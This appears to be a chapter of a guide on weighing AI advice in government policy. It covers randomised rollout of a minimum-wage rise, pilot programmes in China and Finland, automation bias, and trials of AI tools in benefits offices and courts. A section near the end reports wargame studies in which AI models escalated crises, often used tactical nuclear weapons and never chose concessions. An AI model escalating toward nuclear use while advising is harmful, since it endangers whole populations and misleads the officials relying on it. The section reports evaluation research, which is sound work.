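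A threshold can be used to measure a policy's effects because people or firms just above and just below it are usually very similar. Campbell suggested measuring the effects of military service by comparing men slightly shorter than 6 feet 6 inches with men slightly taller, whom the American army rejected. The height limit doesn't have to be sensible, but officials have to apply it strictly. If they make exceptions, they should record them and leave those cases out of the analysis.

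Employers can change their size to stay below a threshold, which men near the height limit could not do. A café with nine staff might decide not to hire a tenth, so the ministry should use staff numbers from before it announced the rule. Even then, the comparison measures the effect on firms with about ten staff and may be a poor guide to the effect on supermarkets.

A sunset clause forces parliament to look at a policy again, but it doesn't create a comparison group. It can also change how people behave. The café in the earlier example would buy its machine only if the rise added more than £900 to the cost of the work the machine replaced. A permanent rise would add more than that, but one that employers expect to lapse after three years would add only £200 a year, or £600 in total, so the café would keep its staff. The temporary law would therefore make the permanent one look safer than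 it is. A fixed review of a permanent law avoids this problem, but makes it easier for a government to ignore a bad result.

Neither clause can undo every effect of a policy, so when a step is hard to reverse, the evidence has to be gathered before the decision. If the rise closes a factory, repealing it may not bring the factory back, and a country that has joined a currency union can't leave cheaply if a review goes badly.

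### What 60 districts can show

Imagine that the official divides the country into 60 districts and draws lots in public, so that 30 start in April and 30 start a year later. Just before the second group starts, the ministry checks what percentage of the affected workers, those who used to earn less than the new minimum, are still in work. Suppose the change in this percentage varies between districts with an SD of 1.5 points for reasons unrelated to the rise. The standard error of the gap between the two groups is

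1.5 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 0.39 points.

Researchers usually call an effect detectable if a trial has an 80% chance of finding it (80% power). They count it as found if luck alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. To be detectable, the true effect must be at least about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 2.8 × 0.39 ≈ 1.1 points.

The model's forecast is 10,000 lost jobs among a million workers, or 1 percentage point, and the trial would miss a loss of that size more than a quarter of the time. The trial is still worth running because the advice changes only if the loss exceeds 7.4 points, which is about 19 standard errors, and the trial would be very unlikely to miss a loss that large. If the trial estimates a loss of 1.0 point, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.8 points, or 2,000 to 18,000 jobs, which excludes even the less favourable break-even of 19,600 jobs.

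Campbell's matched pairs would make the trial more precise. If employment changes in paired districts have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.39 × √(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.27 points. The trial would then detect a 1-point loss about 95% of the time.

The ministry can also make this calculation unreliable by measuring the wrong outcome. If it tracks total employment in a country with 30 million workers, a loss of 74,000 jobs is only about 0.25 points. With a standard error of 0.39, the trial would miss that loss about nine times in ten. Another mistake is to treat a million workers as a million separate observations. This makes the standard error appear to be only about 0.06 points, because it ignores local events, such as a factory closure, that affect many workers in a district at once.

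The trial would replace several of the guesses that widened the model's interval earlier. The official could drop the model's own error and the allowances for novelty and evasion, but keep those for scale and delay. In thousands of jobs, the typical error would fall from 56 to √(4² + 30² + 25²) ≈ 39. If the trial's estimate is a loss of 10,000 jobs, the chance of passing the break-even falls from 13% to about 5%. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns effects that appear only nationwide or after the first year. The trial can't measure the later effects well because the waiting districts stop being a comparison group once they adopt the policy.

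Spillovers between districts can also distort the result. Suppose a national rise would cost 1 point of employment, but in the staged version a further 0.5 points move from the early districts to the waiting ones. Employment falls by 1.5 points in the early districts and rises by 0.5 in the waiting ones, so the measured loss is 2 points, twice the national effect. The measured loss can also be too small, because employers in waiting districts may raise pay to keep their staff, or stop hiring because their own turn is coming.

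Larger districts reduce spillovers, since fewer people live near a boundary, but a country can be divided into fewer of them. With 20 districts instead of 60 and the same standard deviation, the standard error would be 0.67 points. The trial would usually miss a loss of 1 point but still easily detect one of 7.4. The official can look for spillovers by comparing waiting districts that border early ones with waiting districts that don't.

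### The price of waiting

If the earlier figures are right, the rise produces a net gain of £1,038 million a year, so making half the workers wait a year gives up about £519 million. In return, the ministry can cancel the rise in the unlikely event that it turns out badly. Even if the ministry learned the exact number of lost jobs, the option to cancel would save only about £57 million a year on average, using the widened interval. The trial would therefore take at least nine years to recover the £519 million.

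The case for drawing lots to decide which districts go first is much stronger when some would have to wait anyway. If the ministry has enough inspectors for only half the country this April, drawing lots costs almost nothing extra. Campbell pointed out that governments rarely introduce a reform everywhere at once, and that the order usually depends on convenience.

Another objection is that, for a year, two cleaners doing the same work in neighbouring districts would have different legal minimum wages. Campbell defended lotteries as the fairest way to share something scarce, such as the polio vaccine during its first trials, when most children had to go without it anyway. That defence applies to a higher minimum wage only if there are too few inspectors to enforce it everywhere at once. But a public draw at least stops well-connected districts from using their influence to go first, and workers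 in the waiting districts get the rise a year later unless the results are bad.

Randomised trials of social programmes can be large, according to *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments*. American researchers once thought such trials had to be small and tightly controlled, but their welfare reform studies proved them wrong.

### Filing the forecast and the results that would count against it

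In a later essay, Campbell complained that economists and other expert advisers generally don't use the results of past decisions to correct what they think they know, according to AcaWiki's *The Experimenting Society*. An official can avoid this by filing the model's forecast before anyone draws lots. The file already holds the claims and model version, and the official should add the full prompt, a forecast for every outcome the trial will measure, and the method the ministry will use to calculate the result. The official should also add rival forecasts, for example from a labour economist and a meta-analysis. If the economist predicts a loss of 3 points and the model a loss of 1 point, the trial can distinguish between the two forecasts, because they differ by about five standard errors.

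The results that should stop the policy differ from those that should count against the model. The model's 80% interval was a loss of 0 to 30,000 jobs, or 0 to 3 points. Because the trial's estimate can easily be off by 0.8 points in either direction, the official could file the following rules.

| Trial's estimate for affected workers | What happens to the rise | The model's interval |
|---|---|---|
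| Gain of more than 0.8 points | Extend it on schedule | Wrong |
| Anything from that to a loss of 3.8 points | Extend it on schedule | Not contradicted |
| Loss of 3.8 to 6.6 points | Extend it on schedule | Wrong |
| Loss of 6.6 to 8.2 points | Postpone the second group and keep measuring | Wrong |
| Loss of more than 8.2 points | Stop and switch to the tax credit | Wrong |

A loss of 5 points would mean that the model was badly wrong about jobs but right to recommend the rise. In the table, £1 counts equally whoever gains or loses it. A minister who gives five times the weight to the losses of people who lose their jobs would have to stop at a loss of about 1.6 points, which the trial is barely precise enough to detect. A cautious minister might also choose a lower limit because some jobs will disappear only after the first year.

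One trial gives less evidence about the model than about the policy. A well-calibrated model's 80% interval misses the actual result one time in five. Suppose a poorly calibrated model's interval misses half the time, and the official initially thinks the model is equally likely to be either kind. A miss raises the chance that it is poorly calibrated from 50% to 71%, and a hit lowers it only to 38%.

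The official can learn more by also filing the steps behind the forecast. If the model predicts few job losses because employers will pass two-thirds of the cost on to customers, it should also predict how much prices will rise in the early districts. If few jobs disappear but prices don't change, the forecast was right but the explanation was wrong, and the model's forecast for the next wage rise deserves less trust.

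The ministry also has to measure things the same way throughout. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, the number of recorded petty thefts rose sharply because he had also reformed the record-keeping. Recorded murders, which are harder to leave unrecorded, hardly changed. Campbell wanted the political opposition to be able to add its own measures of success, with both parties auditing the records. Under that rule, a union could add hours worked and an employers' federation could add closures.

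### Lessons from China's pilots

China has tested policies locally on a larger scale than almost any other country. A central ministry typically publishes guidelines and picks trial sites or asks for volunteers, sometimes in several rounds, before the government decides whether to adopt the policy nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to trace 633 such experiments between 1980 and 2020. About 54% led to national policies.

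The official guidance was that sites should be fairly representative, but in 80.7% of the experiments they were richer on average than other places. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to politicians' incentives. Local leaders with better promotion prospects took part in more experiments, and a province got 28.8% more of a ministry's experiments when the new minister had previously worked there. Sites that the central government assigned were more representative than those that volunteered.

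Local governments also tried harder during trials, spending about 5% more on the budget area under test. Wang and Yang found no such increase elsewhere when the policy went national. The central government didn't fully allow for this. If a county's income from land doubled by luck during a trial, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national, although the windfall had nothing to do with whether the policy worked.

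After national adoption, the policies' effects on local economic growth were 74% smaller than at the trial sites. A policy that appeared to add 1 point to growth in its trial could be expected to add about 0.26 points in the rest of the country. Some of this drop would probably occur even with representative sites and normal effort, because policies are more likely to be adopted when chance inflates their trial results. Wang and Yang (2025), the peer-reviewed version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, has the same main findings about sites, effort and the central government's mistakes.

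The experiments may still have been better than none, but Wang and Yang didn't attempt that comparison. One reform gave county governments more control over their finances by letting them bypass the prefectures above them. The first sites were mostly rich counties, which benefited, but poorer counties that joined later did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that the average effect across the country would have been about zero. The trial had spread to more than 1,100 counties when it ended in 2015, and the government never adopted the reform nationally. If it had judged the reform by the first sites alone, it might have made a serious mistake by adopting it nationwide.

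The same bias could make a minimum wage rise look safer than it is. Suppose the rise affects a million workers, half in rich districts and half in poor ones, and eliminates 0.5% of their jobs in the rich districts and 3% in the poor ones. A pilot in rich districts would suggest a national loss of 5,000 jobs, when the true figure is 17,500. Choosing the early districts by lot from all the districts removes this error. To keep extra effort in the early districts from distorting the results, the ministry would also have to give them no more inspectors or business support than it could afford to give the whole country.

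China now has less local variation to learn from. The number of new policy experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports that tighter central control since 2013 has reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost.

### Finland's basic income trial

In 2017 and 2018, Finland tested a basic income, a regular payment that people keep whether or not they work. It paid €560 a month to 2,000 people in place of their minimum unemployment benefit. *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* describes how officials chose them at random from people aged 25 to 58 who were already receiving benefits. Nobody could volunteer or refuse, so the trial avoided the selection problem of China's pilots.

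Recipients kept the payment if they found work, so they gained much more financially from working. In a job paying €2,000 a month, people in the comparison group lost an average of 65.5% of their earnings to taxes and reduced benefits, while recipients lost 42.5%. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, found that recipients worked 1.5 days more in the first year (95% interval −2.3 to 5.4) than the comparison group, which averaged 49 days.

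The trial ruled out a large effect of basic income on employment, but didn't establish whether there was any effect. The share of earnings that people kept rose from 34.5% to 57.5%, an increase of 67%. The top of the interval, 5.4 days, is an 11% increase in work. For each 1% rise in the reward for working, employment therefore rose by at most 11 ÷ 67 ≈ 0.16%. VATT's *The Finnish basic income experiment failed to produce any sizable short-term employment* gives the same limit, assuming that dropping compulsory job-search programmes didn't reduce employment.

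The researchers evaluating Finland's basic income experiment had filed their method in advance, including the main period they would study, November 2017 to October 2018. In January 2018, the government tightened the conditions for unemployment benefits through a reform called the activation model. Basic income recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group over the planned period, but nobody can tell how much of that came from the basic income. In *Activation model made evaluating the basic income experiment more complicated*, Hämäläinen and Verho (2020) point out that the reform applied to all unemployed people at once, so researchers couldn't measure its effect separately. If the government had introduced it to unemployed people in random order, researchers might have been able to measure both effects.

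Hämäläinen and Verho estimate that basic income increases employment by 1.5 to 6 days a year, and conclude that it would never be the first choice for raising employment. Both figures are best estimates, so the range understates the uncertainty. The 95% interval for the second year extends to 11.9 days. But even 12 days is a modest response to such a large incentive, so their conclusion probably holds.

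Recipients also reported being more satisfied with their lives and under less mental strain, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020). This is weaker evidence than the employment records because recipients knew they had won the draw, and Campbell warned that people who receive a benefit tend to give grateful answers about it.

The original plan included people with jobs, which would have shown whether a basic income leads them to work less, as the American income-tax experiments found. The tax authority said it needed more time to include them, but the government didn't want a delay for political reasons, so it left them out. Parliament passed the law on 13 December 2016, less than three weeks before the payments began.

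The trial was also too small to affect wages across the country, and recipients knew that the payments would stop after two years. A national basic income would probably require higher taxes, but the trial didn't raise anyone's taxes, so it provides no evidence of how people would respond to an increase.

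## Deciding how much weight the advice may carry

Finland's trial took two years, and another reform still made its results harder to interpret. Most ministers have to decide sooner, using whatever evidence about the model already exists. Before asking the model anything, the official should decide how much influence it may have, because they may be tempted to trust its advice more if they like it.

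### Four roles for a model

A ministry can give a model one of four roles, listed here from the least influence to the most.

1. Search and summary. The model finds and condenses studies, and a person checks every claim that matters.
2. Second opinion. Officials write down their own advice, then ask the model for objections and alternatives.
3. Forecast entered in the record. The minister sees the model's forecast with its interval, and has to give a written reason for assuming anything different.
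4. Default recommendation. Officials do what the model recommends unless they find a reason not to.

How much weight the advice may carry depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether the government could undo it, and how well the model has done on similar decisions.

| | No relevant record | Good record on related questions | Good record on the same kind of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stakes, easy to reverse | Second opinion | Forecast entered in the record | Default recommendation |
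| Large stakes, partly reversible | Search and summary | Second opinion | Forecast entered in the record |
| Extreme stakes, irreversible | Search and summary | Search and summary | Second opinion |

Suppose a ministry wants to reword the letter that tells people they may qualify for a benefit. It can pick 20,000 people, send the old version to a random half and the model's version to the rest, and compare how many apply. Groups of that size are enough to detect a difference of about 2 percentage points, and the ministry can go back to the old letter next month. If the model's versions have done better in most such tests, the ministry can reasonably use the model's next version by default, once someone has checked that it states the law correctly.

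The minimum-wage rise affects a million workers and is only partly reversible, so it belongs in the middle row. A model that has only predicted trials well, as Astra has, could offer a second opinion. If it also did well in a backtest on past wage rises, with no sign of leakage, its forecast could enter the record. Its recommendation could not, because that also depends on how much a lost job counts. (The ministry can file any forecast for later scoring, whatever the model's role.)

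A commitment to defend an ally by force belongs in the bottom row. Nobody has a record of scored advice on such commitments, so the model may only search and summarise.

A failed check should move the advice at least one column to the left. If the model cites a study that doesn't exist or gives forecasts that contradict each other, its good average performance is little reason to trust it in this case. No study has tested this scheme of roles, and a cautious ministry could set the boundaries between them differently.

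When a forecast does enter the record, the official can calculate its weight. If the errors of the model and a labour economist are independent,

weight on the model = (economist's typical error)² ÷ [(economist's typical error)² + (model's typical error)²].

After the earlier widening, the model's typical error on the wage rise was 56,000 jobs. If the economist's typical error is 70,000, a figure invented for this example, and the two sets of errors are uncorrelated, the model's forecast gets a weight of 61%. If the model then forecasts 10,000 lost jobs and the economist forecasts 30,000, the combined forecast is about 18,000, with a typical error of 44,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, even the best weights only reduce the typical error to about 54,000. A ministry that has never scored its economists' forecasts would have to start doing so to replace the invented figure with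 a real one.

### Why a signature is a weak safeguard

Leaving the final decision to a minister protects people only if the minister, or someone on the minister's staff, would notice that the AI's advice was wrong. Governments often reassure the public that a person makes the final decision. A British government spokesperson, for example, told Tech.eu that ministers do so "as the public would expect".

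The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when signs of error are visible. Studies of aviation and monitoring found that people acted on wrong advice from automated systems and overlooked problems the systems failed to flag. The bias varies with the task, the design of the software and how accountable people are. In one of the report's main examples, an experiment with 2,784 people, participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took more effort.

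*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes that experiment in full. American crowdworkers checked ten greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one. The second group let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Accuracy was about the same in both groups after adjusting for other differences between participants. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of harm than the safety report's summary suggests.

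More worryingly, participants caught only 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what to count, compared with 82% of typos such as swapped digits. An official reviewing the wage advice may similarly spot a wrong digit in the number of workers but miss that the forecast relies on a study of a single town. If 10 in 100 memos contain an error like that and officials catch 31% of them, about seven signed memos reach the minister with the error still in them.

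Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. This made no clear difference, though the bonus was only 75p. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but the researchers didn't randomly assign attitudes, and fewer than half of the participants had answered the attitude survey. Still, a ministry loses little by giving the review to a sceptic.

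Professionals don't always defer to AI. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on decisions about pretrial release and sentencing. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports an experiment that randomly determined whether a judge saw a risk score for the defendant in each case. Seeing the score didn't make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made them less accurate. Requiring a person's signature could therefore also fail if the signer ignores a correct warning.

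A ministry can measure how often its reviewers catch errors. The safety report mentions "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff depend too much on AI. The official could plant a known error in some memos, see who catches it, and remove it before the memo is passed on. Twenty drills are enough for a rough estimate. If staff catch 12 of the 20 errors, the true share they catch is probably between 36% and 81%.

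Relying on AI can also weaken people's skills. The safety report cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began using it. Officials who want to still be able to spot bad wage forecasts should therefore keep making some of their own. Writing down their estimate before they see the model's also makes them less likely to anchor on the model's number.

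### Testing the adviser by lot

A government raises its minimum wage only occasionally and can't rerun the decision, but its officials make thousands of smaller decisions a year. It can randomly choose some of those smaller decisions to receive AI help and compare their results with the rest.

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, ran such a trial in Colorado's unemployment-benefit office. Their tool drafted follow-up questions for claimants and their former employers. Eight adjudicators, who decide whether people qualify, worked on 200 past claims. Each alternated weekly between working with and without the tool, and a lottery decided who started with it. Six reviewers then compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

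The tool saved an average of only four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers found no clear improvement in quality, though all eight adjudicators called it useful. The reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questions the office had originally sent, by 54% to 31%, but they also preferred the drafts that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to those original questions, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators may have been better than average, had more time, or taken more care because they knew someone would compare their work. Without the unaided drafts for comparison, Colorado might have bought the tool because its users liked it and reviewers preferred its drafts to the original questions.

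The trial was small, and the tool ran on Llama 3 8B, a modest model that is old by late 2026. Two adjudicators said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed, and they wrote better questions with it. AI help may therefore narrow the gap between officials, but two people are far too few to establish this.

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann report a much larger trial in Pakistan, in which they randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 courts to one of three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT, an assistant built for the country's trial courts, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT but only general training on technology and law. The third got only the general training. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, the participants were about half of the country's trial judges, and only a quarter had ever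 used a language model.

Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that the median district was resolving 6.3% more cases by the time 487 judges had completed the special training. Appeals also fell slightly, which is mild evidence that the judges weren't trading accuracy for speed, but many people who lose unfairly never appeal. The paper doesn't report how often the assistant invented facts or sources.

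A labour ministry could run a similar trial on its own briefings. It would have to choose whether to randomise access to the model by briefing, by official or by office. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) sorts existing trials by choices like this. Randomising by briefing needs the fewest people, but an official who learns something from the model may use it in a later, unaided briefing. Randomising by office avoids most of this problem but needs more briefings.

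Suppose 40 offices each write 20 briefings, and half the offices get AI help. Reviewers who don't know which briefings had AI help find a serious error in 20% of the unaided ones and 12% of the aided ones. If all 800 briefings were independent, the 95% interval for the 8-point gap would run from about 3 to 13 points. But briefings from the same office tend to resemble each other. Even with a within-office correlation of 0.05, the 800 briefings give only about as much information as 410 independent ones, and the interval widens to between about 1 and 15 points.

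None of the trials above tested advice to ministers. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, a registered trial in Sri Lanka, comes closer. It will study whether an AI platform helps economic policymakers use evidence, a question the researchers describe as untested. The trial is due to run from July 2026 to January 2028.

### What official rules cover

Ireland's rules come closest to governing advice to ministers. Under the finance department's interim strategy, staff should not use AI to generate memos for the government, ministers' speeches or answers to parliamentary questions, according to The Irish Times. The enterprise department allows AI for research, first drafts and supporting decisions, provided staff make their own value judgements. The health department bars generative AI from official work without an approved business case. Hosford (2026) reported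 in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* that, as of August 2026, civil servants could use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers for members of parliament or the media.

Most of these rules govern who writes a document. An official could ask a model whether to raise the minimum wage, adopt its whole argument and type the memo by hand without breaking a ban on AI-generated memos. Another official who did all the thinking and had AI tidy the wording might break it. The defence department's rule is closer to the real concern because it forbids using AI to replace human judgement in developing policy, but it would be hard to enforce.

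The UK relies more on disclosure. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard sets out what departments must publish about the algorithms they use, including AI. An entry for a chatbot wouldn't necessarily show what a minister had asked it, and Peter Kyle's questions to ChatGPT became public only through a freedom-of-information request. Tennison notes that the government's advisory panel on responsible AI reviews some projects but can't give assurance that public bodies are using AI responsibly.

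Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is stricter but has a different purpose. The Decision Lab's *AI in Public Policy* explains that officials must assess a system's impact before using it, and that the resulting risk level determines the safeguards. For higher-risk systems, these include notice to the people affected, an explanation they can understand, a human who can step in, and a way to challenge the result. These safeguards suit a decision about one person's benefits but not advice on a national minimum wage, where the decision affects millions of people and is usually challenged politically.

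A ministry could extend the Irish and Canadian rules to policy advice with fairly little effort. Each memo would state which model the official consulted, what role it had, and what changed as a result. A minister could then see that the forecast of 10,000 lost jobs came from a model and that the economist had forecast 30,000.

### Models in simulated crises

Researchers can't score models on real wars, so they test them in simulated ones. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run fictional nations in wargames. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. That same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

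The concern remains with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
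| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's 14% comes from only two games, and in both, the simulation's random accidents turned a less extreme choice into all-out war. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. An official who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it restrained. Payne notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Every game also had a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat concessions as defeat. There were no human players for comparison.

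*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested single decisions instead of whole games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, about half of them on escalation. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers. The lowest rate was for Baidu's ERNIE and the highest for Zhipu's GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, although it was also the model that most often chose not to escalate.

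That 1.9% is a rate per decision, so it is less reassuring next to Payne's figures than it seems. A model with a 1.9% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would have a 26% chance of using one at least once in 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games. The rates in Payne's games were still much higher, perhaps because an opponent was escalating too.

All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. A minister who asked once might get different advice from a colleague who asked the same question a minute later. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may be strategically appropriate, but their test can't show whether they are because it has no correct answers. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates are probably out of date. For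 a real commitment, anyone who wants a model to do more than find and summarise information should have to show that its advice is more consistent than this.

### Relying on one model

The gap between 8% and 23% also means that a ministry partly chooses its advice when it chooses a supplier. Procurement officials may choose a supplier based on price and security without noticing that their choice could affect what a minister hears in a crisis.

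The supplier can also change the model or withdraw it. The ministry's trials and backtests apply only to the version it tested, so the contract should require notice of any change. The official can then rerun the filed prompts on the new version before anyone relies on it. Colorado avoided the problem by downloading an open model and running it on computers the agency controlled. This also kept claimants' data inside the agency, but limited the choice to models its computers could run.

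A bigger risk arises if many governments consult the same model. Suppose 20 governments ask whether to raise their minimum wage, and each has a 5% chance of getting seriously wrong advice. On average, one of them will get bad advice whether or not they share a model. If their advisers are independent, even half of them getting bad advice is extremely unlikely. But if they all use one model, and any mistake it makes is repeated for every government, there is a 5% chance that all 20 get bad advice.

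They would also find it harder to discover the mistake. If all 20 governments raise the wage by 10% in the same year, researchers have none left from which to build a synthetic control. Governments already get some of the same advice, for example from the International Monetary Fund, and economists often learn from the same textbooks. But a popular model could spread one recommendation faster, and countries might not know that others had received it.

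Two rivals in a military crisis might consult the same model. Payne had each model play a copy of itself only once, which is too few games to show whether sharing a model makes escalation more or less likely.

### What it costs to refuse good advice

Bans and strict tests have drawbacks too. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A lottery determined whether they had access to an algorithm's assessment. In a sample of 4,681, Grimon and Mills found that access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29%. It also reduced investigators' surveillance of Black children. At that rate, an agency that refused the algorithm and saw 100 such admissions could have prevented 29 of them by using it.

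*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports another trial, with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score arranged foster care or services for more of the highest-risk children, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. The drop in reports is a good sign, but it doesn't measure the harm of removing a child who would have been safe at home.

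Precautions can also make a tool less useful. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* found that Copilot had limited value for complex work, and attributed this to the tool's own limits, the privacy and security restrictions on it, or both.

These results strengthen the case for using AI to help with decisions that officials make thousands of times, where random assignment can show whether the help works. They are weaker evidence for using AI on a national reform. The child-protection tools calculated scores from case records, which is a narrower task than advising on the minimum wage, and similar scores didn't improve the bail decisions.

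But an official who rejects the wage advice until it is certain is making a choice too. On the earlier figures for workers alone, the rise brings a net gain of £1,038 million a year if it eliminates 10,000 jobs and a net loss of £420 million if it eliminates 100,000. If these are the only possibilities, the rise is worth adopting when the chance of the better one is above

420 ÷ (420 + 1,038) ≈ 29%.

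Demanding 95% certainty would mean turning down many good policies. But by the same calculation, an adviser recommending a military commitment has to be right more than 99% of the time if a mistaken commitment would do 99 times as much harm as missing a justified one. No model, general or diplomat has a record that could support such confidence, so the minister should look for a smaller step that the government can reverse, whoever gives the advice.
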